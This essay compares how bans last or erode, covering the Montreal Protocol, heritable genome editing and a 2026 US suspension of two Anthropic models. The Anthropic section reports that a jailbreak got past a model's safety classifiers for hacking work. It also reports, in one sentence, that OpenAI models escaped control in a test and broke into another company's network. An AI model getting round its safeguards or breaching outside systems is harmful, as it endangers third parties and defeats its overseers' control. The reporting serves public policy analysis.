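The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and reached 10.5 million square miles (27 million km²) on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track. Separating the effects of weather from those of chemistry takes decades of continuous measurement, and the monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

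### Why the ban held

The ban is usually said to have held because substitutes were available at a tolerable cost, and the timing mostly supports this. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. But it had shelved its research on substitutes around 1980, when it saw no prospect of further rules and so no market for a more expensive product. Substitutes were developed partly because companies expected a ban, so someone judging the treaty by what was on sale in 1985 would have thought it too costly.

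The benefits were also unusually large for a country acting alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an American government estimate that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancers. If no other country had joined, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, so the United States had little reason to leave.

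The small number of producers helped governments negotiate and check compliance in the 1980s. But that number matters less than it seems to, because CFC-11 is not hard to make. The illegal Chinese supply came from small plants, long after the big companies had stopped production.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits held the treaty together, since once most countries had joined, any country outside would lose its suppliers and customers. The threat probably did persuade countries that exported cars and refrigerators, such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. But China and India, which had known of the trade limits since 1987, joined only in 1991 and 1992, after rich countries had promised the fund. Both incentives were present by then, but the promise of money better explains the timing.

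Atmospheric measurement explains why cheating on CFC-11 ended within about a year of its discovery. Factories that sell CFC-11 for foam cannot keep it out of the air, so their production is harder to hide than a weapons laboratory. Measurement does not explain why countries joined the ban.

### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and inhalers, do not damage ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. By 2016 the world's use of them was growing by 10% to 15% a year. That October, governments added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment, which is not a ban because its cap falls over time but never reaches zero.

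Under the Kigali Amendment, rich countries began cutting HFCs in 2019 and must reach an 85% cut by 2036. Most developing countries came under limits in 2024 and must reach an 80% cut by 2045. A smaller group of mostly hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, starts in 2028 and must reach an 85% cut by 2047. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment by October 2026, and almost all of them had met their first targets. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the same source. Without the amendment, HFC emissions would nearly triple between 2020 and 2050.

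The 2024 figure covers only one year, and the hardest cuts are still ahead. Developing countries are also still phasing out HCFCs, the earlier substitutes for CFCs. Their latest reported use was 12,857 tonnes, weighted for ozone damage, and the limit from 2025 is 11,635, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the ExCom97* (2025). The agency also calculates that between 2014 and 2024 factories made 19,976 tonnes more than countries reported using, enough for 1.7 years of use at the new limit. Inhaler makers, who had needed an exemption to keep using CFCs, now have to replace HFC propellants.

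## Human cloning and heritable genome editing

The limits on human cloning and on editing the genes of future children are narrower than the ban on CFCs. Doctors may edit patients' genes, and scientists in some countries may edit or clone embryos in a laboratory, but almost no country allows anyone to start a pregnancy with one of those embryos.

*Genome editing* means changing DNA at a chosen place. Since 2012 the usual tool has been CRISPR, which pairs a protein that cuts DNA with a short guide molecule that leads it to the right spot. The cell repairs the cut, and researchers use the repair to delete or rewrite a gene. CRISPR made editing much cheaper and easier because older tools needed a new protein for every target (Guttinger, 2017, *Trust in Science*).

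In sickle cell disease, faulty haemoglobin bends red blood cells out of shape. A fetus uses another form of haemoglobin, which the disease does not affect. In a treatment called Casgevy, doctors take blood-forming stem cells from a patient, edit them to make the fetal form again, and put them back. British and American regulators approved it in 2023, and Britain has now extended the approval to children aged five and over (Delange, 2026, *UK approves CRISPR gene therapy for children aged five and over*).

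In June 2026, Columbia University scientists reported using base editing, a newer method that avoids cutting both strands of DNA, to edit the genes that control fetal haemoglobin in human embryos (Brown, 2026, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*). If such an embryo became a child, the child's eggs or sperm could carry the change, and later generations could inherit it. Making changes that can be inherited in this way is called *heritable genome editing*.

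To make a cloned embryo, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a cell from an existing person. They may do this to obtain stem cells for research or to produce a baby. The second use is called *reproductive cloning*.

| | Editing a patient's cells | Editing or cloning an embryo for research | Starting a pregnancy with an edited or cloned embryo |
|---|---|---|---|
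| Who could inherit the change | Nobody | Nobody, because the embryo never reaches a womb | The child and its descendants |
| Britain | Approved treatment | Legal with a licence, up to 14 days | Crime, with an exception for mitochondrial disease |
| United States | Approved treatment | Legal in most states, but without federal money | Regulators may not consider trials of editing; no federal statute names cloning |
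| China | Legal in trials | Legal up to 14 days | Crime since 2021 |
| Editing policies in a 2020 survey of 106 countries | Not counted | 11 permit, 23 prohibit, some with exceptions | None permits, 75 prohibit, some with exceptions |

### Laws against cloning and heritable editing

In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. Eleven months later the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, opened for signature a protocol banning any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. In November 2001 a British court ruled that the country's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, because they were not created by fertilisation. Within three weeks Parliament made placing such an embryo in a woman's womb a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

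A worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning failed even though hardly any government defended the practice. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001, but the United States and others insisted that it also ban cloning for research. The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. The same disagreement blocked a federal ban in the United States, where the House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003 and the Senate passed neither.

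The Council of Europe adopted the main treaty on heritable editing, the Oviedo Convention, in 1997, before CRISPR gene editing existed. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease (Hildt, 2016, *Human Germline Interventions*), and only if they do not aim to alter the genome of any descendants. Around thirty countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany have not, but each has its own ban on heritable editing.

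In the United States, the barrier to heritable genome editing is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for about a decade. A company that wants to test a drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application that involves a heritable change to an embryo and treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never begin. The ban would end if Congress did not renew the rider, as California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras ended when the state legislature did not renew it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

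The best count of national rules is in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020). Of the 106 countries surveyed, 70 prohibited heritable editing outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and 31 had no clear position. Darnovsky leads the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, but the team published its data for others to check. The count includes guidelines that carry no penalty, and most of the laws predate gene editing and do not mention it, according to *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The count is also six years old, so it omits the ethics guidelines South Africa published in 2024, which set conditions for research on heritable editing. Lawyers there disagree about whether an earlier statute forbids it.

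### The 14-day limit

Many countries require scientists who study embryos in a dish to stop at a fixed age. The limit comes from the Warnock Report, which a British government committee published in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Research must end after 14 days, or earlier if the *primitive streak* appears, the line of cells that marks where the body will form. Until about then, an embryo can still split into twins. Mary Warnock, who chaired the committee, defended a plain number because "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*.

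For three decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos barely constrained researchers, since nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines laboratories follow worldwide, removed growth beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It suggested case-by-case review in countries where the law and public opinion allowed such work. The same guidelines still ruled out heritable editing for the time being and reproductive cloning altogether.

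*UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, published by the British fertility and genetics charity PET, reports that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), Britain's fertility regulator, now wants researchers to be able to apply to study human embryos for up to 28 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has found a strong case for a maximum of 30 days, under strict conditions. Only Parliament can change the limit, and it has not done so. If it does, case-by-case permission will replace a fixed limit soon after scientists gained a reason to exceed it.

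### The births of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection by washing the virus out of sperm, so the twins gained little in return for the risk. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that protects some people. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019.

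That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced the scientist to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China had relied mainly on guidelines and regulations, but in 2021 it responded to the case by amending its criminal law to punish anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

In 2015, David Baltimore and other scientists followed the model of Asilomar and called for a halt to heritable editing in patients while research continued. Guttinger doubted that this approach could work. Researchers can study altered bacteria in a sealed room, but they cannot learn how an edit affects a person over a lifetime without creating that person.

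After the births, Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, and 17 colleagues called for a global moratorium in *Nature* in March 2019. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, was one of them. They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, with no births from edited embryos. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave notice, consulted others for about two years and had broad public agreement at home. Not everyone wanted a moratorium. The organisers of an international summit in Hong Kong, held days after He's announcement, had judged trials too risky but thought it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

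### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain has made an exception to its ban on heritable genetic change for diseases caused by faulty mitochondrial genes. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can kill a baby within days.

Doctors in Newcastle use a method called *pronuclear transfer*. An embryologist fertilises one of the mother's eggs and one from a donor. Before either egg divides, she replaces the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child gets about 20,000 genes from the parents and 37 from the donor. A daughter can pass the donor's genes on to her children.

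In 2008 Parliament gave ministers power to make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease if both houses approved. The House of Commons voted for the exception by 382 to 128 in February 2015, after scientific reviews and a public consultation. The regulator, the HFEA, approved "cautious clinical use" the following year and licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. It still decides each case individually and gives permission only to women at very high risk of passing on a serious disease who have no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child.

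The government had also made mitochondrial donation easier to permit by using the term "genetic modification" only for changes to nuclear DNA, so the treatment did not count. Robert Winston, a fertility doctor who supported the treatment, was among those who thought this definition misleading.

By July 2025 the regulator had approved 35 patients for treatment (HFEA, 2025). Newcastle Hospitals reported that 8 of the 22 women treated became pregnant. Seven of them had given birth to eight babies, including a pair of twins, and one was still pregnant. The babies had either no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA or far less than the amount that causes symptoms. Eight young children are too few to reveal rare or late harms. Parliament has kept the exception as narrow as it was in 2015.

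Clinics elsewhere have been less careful. The first baby from a transfer of this kind was born in 2016 to a woman who had lost two children to mitochondrial disease. Her American doctors put the embryo into her womb in Mexico, because the American rider blocks mitochondrial donation too. Clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas now sell the technique to older women with no such disease, on the theory that a young donor's mitochondria will revive their eggs. One in Kyiv charges from $7,400. Liu (2026), in *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, a Chinese summary of a *Nature* investigation, found little evidence for this theory. One study had 25 participants and six births, another had 30 participants and one birth, and neither had a control group.

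### The pressure of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 three organisations from the gene therapy industry and profession called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They cited its unproven safety, the small number of patients who need it and the lack of ethical agreement. They also wanted governments to strengthen legal bans and restrict access to the necessary equipment (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025).

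The Alliance's members develop treatments like Casgevy, so a ban on editing embryos does them little harm and protects them from competition. A scandal over a child harmed by embryo editing could also turn the public against their work. Their judgement on safety may still be right, but the companies that know most about gene editing have reasons to support this ban, whereas American software companies fought the limits on encryption.

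The pressure comes from small start-ups. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company, soon called Manhattan Genomics, to pursue embryo editing. It closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. A rival, Preventive, has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), and a third company, Bootstrap Bio, has looked at a lightly regulated zone in Honduras for trials on adults.

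Origin Genomics has said it will work only in the United States. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that Tie hopes to get around the federal limits through state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments the FDA has not approved. Most of these laws require a first safety trial, which the rider prevents, though some newer ones cover treatments made for a single patient. Companies also face a private barrier. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses base editing and other CRISPR tools but forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes.

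Some observers expected the Trump administration to loosen the rules because it favours deregulation and fertility treatment. But making a baby from an edited embryo was still illegal in the United States in late September 2026 (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

### Moral agreement or lack of demand

Few couples need heritable editing, because clinics can already screen embryos. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene and a child needs two to fall ill, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting both. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is (1/4)^5, or about 1 in 1,000, so the couple can usually pick a healthy one. Screening can't help if both parents have the disease, since neither has a healthy copy to pass on.

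Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass a disorder to every embryo. But up to 200 couples in India may be in this position because of the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease.

Moral agreement on heritable editing is weaker than the list of national bans suggests. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, majorities in all 20 countries polled approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. Yet in 16 of those countries most people called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2018 the Nuffield Council concluded that embryo editing could be permissible in some circumstances, as Williams reported in *Bioethics Council*. The organisers of the most recent international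 summit, held in London in 2023, opposed heritable editing because evidence of its safety was missing and public debate was unfinished. Experts mostly agree that it should not be done yet, but fewer say it should never be done.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) suggests that moral unease can give way to strong demand. Many people objected to it in the 1970s, but millions of infertile couples wanted it, and in 2023 it accounted for 2.6% of American births. Mitochondrial donation complicates the argument, because Parliament made an exception to a ban for only a few dozen families. The number of patients evidently matters less when they are sympathetic and doctors can show that the treatment is reasonably safe.

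Nobody can yet show that heritable editing is safe. CRISPR often changes some of an embryo's cells and not others, a result called *mosaicism*. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may be correctly edited when others are not. Until someone solves this, a government can cite safety to refuse even couples with the strongest case for editing, without deciding whether it has a moral objection. The limit on heritable editing has therefore not been tested the way encryption controls were when online shops needed strong keys.

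The ban on reproductive cloning seems stronger. No leading scientific body has proposed a pathway towards it, and nobody has produced evidence of a cloned human baby in the three decades since Dolly the sheep. But demand is even lower here, and the risks are clear: when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy infants. Cloning therefore doesn't clearly distinguish between the two explanations either.

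Demand for editing could grow. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with couples who have no healthy embryos but could imagine extending it to women who produce only a few embryos. Current methods edit embryos before clinics can screen them, so doctors would have to edit the healthy ones too. The biologist Max Berry told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that disease was the wrong target, because screening already deals with it, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. That market would be far larger than a dozen births a year, but experts doubt that editing could make babies smarter, since intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing.

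## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic, an American AI company, to give foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. People had already started using both models, whereas few people yet want the kinds of embryo editing that are forbidden. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. The department lifted the controls after 18 days.

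Claude models write text and computer code on request. In April Anthropic had released an earlier Mythos model that could find unknown flaws in software and exploit them without human help. A bank could use it to find and repair holes in its own systems, but a criminal could use it to break in. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies, then to about 40 more, so they could repair their software before hackers found the flaws. The company calls this programme Project Glasswing.

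### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the new models came out, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary scheme for *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer may give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

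The scheme gives agencies no authority to require licences for new models. They had until 1 August to design it, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strict *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials did not object.

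By 11 June, Amazon's researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that let them use Fable 5 for some cybersecurity work it should have refused. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak that day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

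Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. They had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. By the company's account, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues argued that the jailbreak was simple and that people could do the same with other models. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models worldwide.

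Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could obey Lutnick's order only by cutting off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

### A licence requirement for one company

American export law covers goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department usually publishes lists of what needs a licence, but it can also privately tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs one. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

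Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access to it. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and imposed the requirement "until further notice". A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Releasing controlled technology to such a person on American soil counts as an export (a *deemed export*), as it did for encryption software in the 1990s, so Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too.

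Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

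Both provisions fit the case poorly. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model itself. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The second provision concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to the whole world.

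The department could answer that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because programmers can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

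On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. A week later the department lifted the controls, much as it had relaxed its encryption rules while Bernstein's case was still in the courts.

### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

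Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because officials could judge it by who would be using it. Fable 5 was for the general public and depended on its classifiers. On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The department published no rule to replace its ban. Company policy, promises and a threat remained, and the table sorts these by what they restrict.

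| What remained after 30 June | What it restricts | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|
| A new classifier that blocks more cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 | Uses | Anthropic, working with the government |
| Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations at first | Users | The government and Anthropic together |
| Early government access to major new models and their safeguards | The developer | Anthropic, as a commitment |
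| Reports to the government of malicious activity and serious jailbreaks | The developer | Anthropic, as a commitment |
| Possible return of the licence requirement | The developer, and through it every user | The Commerce Department |

The classifier comes closest to a use-based rule. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But no law requires the classifier, and Anthropic expects to keep adjusting it.

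The safeguard also responds to the wording of a request, not the reason for it. A test of purpose like the one in the chemical weapons treaty would be hard to apply, because the safeguard cannot easily distinguish people looking for a flaw to repair from those looking for one to exploit. Anthropic accepts that the new safeguard interrupts more harmless programming work.

Such refusals can hinder people defending against cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, lost control of some models during a test, and the models broke into another company's network. Five senators say in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too much of the work.

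The limit on Mythos 5 outlasted the legal control that produced it. After 30 June Anthropic needed no licence to offer the model abroad, but it still restricted access to the approved American organisations and continued to discuss with officials which others to add. The remaining duties are *entity-based rules* because they bind the company however its models are used. Lutnick said he could reimpose restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

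### Was the danger serious?

The government argued that Anthropic had put a dangerous tool on public sale and would not fix it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak, that officials asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

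Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the decision, because "is informed" letters do not require such a review.

Anthropic called the finding narrow. It tested other models on the same flaws and reported that several weaker ones could find them too, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. The *New York Times* later reported that some officials involved had come to see Amazon's report as misleading.

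Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this jailbreak gave an attacker little they could not get elsewhere. The government's wider worry remains, because the model behind the safeguards was far better at hacking than anything else on sale, and a better jailbreak might unlock those abilities. Anthropic answers that it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a small breach exposes only those. No tester had found a *universal* jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that somebody would probably find one eventually.

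The dispute therefore depends on which standard the government applies, and Lutnick did not specify one in his letter. If a government allows no jailbreaks, it has to stop every company's new models, since nobody knows how to make a model that can't be jailbroken. If it asks whether a model adds to the danger from models already on sale, Amazon's finding was a weak reason for a recall.

Some members of Congress shared the government's concern. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat advanced hacking abilities as a matter of national security, but warned against disadvantaging American companies and allies (CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, 2026). Others wanted the government to do more and to act earlier. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said he would vote for mandatory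 reviews of new models, and the Republican senator Todd Young did not want to rely on companies' own judgement (both in Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate*, 2026).

Critics mostly objected to the process. Senator Angus King doubted the government's motives because the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had skipped steps that the 2018 statute requires and whether it had tested rival models in the same way.

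Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it later asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Large companies often prefer rules that their competitors must follow too, but the five senators also asked for a statute, and they thought the government might have had real security concerns.

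### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies, at the request of two White House offices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against hackers.

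The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, then tested the models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer officials' questions. The company released the models to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

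Officials had moved from recalling a model to limiting one before its release, without a licence requirement or any other published order. Cooperation was voluntary under the 2 June order, but OpenAI was deciding whether to cooperate while Fable 5 was still offline. Someone familiar with the Anthropic letter had already told Axios that it created "a de-facto licensing regime".

### European reactions

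European politicians saw the shutdown as proof that the US government could switch off technology Europe depends on. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called it a "wake-up call", and Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not build on access that a foreign government can end overnight. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports similar alarm in Britain. The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Nine days earlier, it had proposed laws to strengthen Europe's own cloud and AI industries.

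In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Théodore Christakis, who studies AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks it is a mistake to describe the suspension as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He points out that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. They then used export law, which applies to foreigners, because it was the strongest tool immediately available. He still thinks nationality was a bad filter, because the order covered a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal. He adds that European governments have themselves argued for restricting AI models that are not safe enough.

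His reading fits the order of events better. But a European hospital that lost the model gains little from knowing that nobody meant to single it out, and its government has just as much reason to look for other suppliers.

### What 18 days can show

The Commerce Department's ban weakened in the usual stages, but very quickly. At first it applied whatever the user's purpose. The department exempted named users after two weeks, then dropped the ban once the company had accepted narrower limits. By comparison, the FAA took more than nine years to get from its 2007 policy on paid drone flights to a general rule.

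That speed is weak evidence that bans on AI models cannot last. Sacks said in the first days that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return as soon as possible. If officials impose a ban to get a concession and lift it once they have it, the ban may have worked. The suspension also covered only two products from one company, and people could still use rival models and Anthropic's older ones. A longer ban on every model with similar abilities would be a better test of whether such bans can last.

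The dates don't explain why the government gave way, either, because in the same 18 days Anthropic built a classifier and made its commitments, security experts and allies protested, and a customer sued. The slower pressures that weakened the encryption controls, such as lost sales and foreign competition, had barely begun. The five senators point out that the share price of a blacklisted Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the shutdown, but this reflects what investors expected, not how many customers switched.

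After the licence requirement ended, the government could still impose another. Lutnick had needed only a letter to stop the models, without a vote or public notice. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary process. By then, OpenAI had held back a release on request, so the ban probably influenced more than the two models it covered.

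## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models lasted 18 days, while the treaty against biological weapons has been in force for 51 years. The table shows both alongside the other cases.

| Case | The ban and who made it | How long it lasted | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists paused two types of experiment in 1974; NIH prohibited six classes in 1976 | 7 months; nearly 6 years | Containment levels, then advance review of risky experiments |
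| Encryption | France barred secret messages without permission; the United States barred exports without a licence | Decades, until 1999 in France and 2000 in the United States | French penalties for refusing to decrypt; one American review per product |
| Drones | The FAA barred paid flights in 2007 | 9½ years | Conditions on weight, height, place and pilot |
| Facial recognition | American cities and states barred police use from 2019; the EU barred live police use in 2025 | About a year in Virginia and 19 months in New Orleans; San Francisco's and the EU's bans remain | Lists of permitted crimes and purposes; Virginia's ban has since returned |
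| Weapons | Treaties of 1972 to 1997 ban biological, chemical and blinding laser weapons and landmines | All four are still law | Nothing, except that five countries swapped the landmine ban for rules on laying mines |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped making CFCs, rich countries first | 30 years so far in rich countries | Nothing; large exemptions remain for feedstock and quarantine |
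| Cloning and heritable editing | Dozens of countries bar pregnancies with cloned or edited embryos | Since the 1990s in several countries | Nothing, except a British exception for mitochondrial disease |
| Two Anthropic models | The Commerce Department barred foreign access without a licence in June 2026 | 18 days | A stricter classifier, a limited list of users and company promises |

The next table marks seven conditions that might have affected how long each ban lasted. A *safe substitute* gives people most of the same benefit without the danger. The entries are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree with some of them.

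| Case | Many lawful users | Safe substitute | Few producers | Visible violations | Foreign availability | Revision procedure | Defined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | From 1978 | Object |
| Encryption | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Object |
| Drones | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Not relevant | Exemptions from 2012 | Purpose |
| Facial recognition | No, mostly police | Partly | No | No | Not relevant | In Virginia | User and purpose |
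| Weapons | Yes, of the ingredients | Yes, other weapons | No | When armies use them | Partly | For lists of chemicals | Purpose, except landmines |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Yes, in time | At first | Yes | Partly | Yes | Object |
| Cloning and heritable editing | No | For most couples | Yes | Partly | Partly | In Britain | Purpose |
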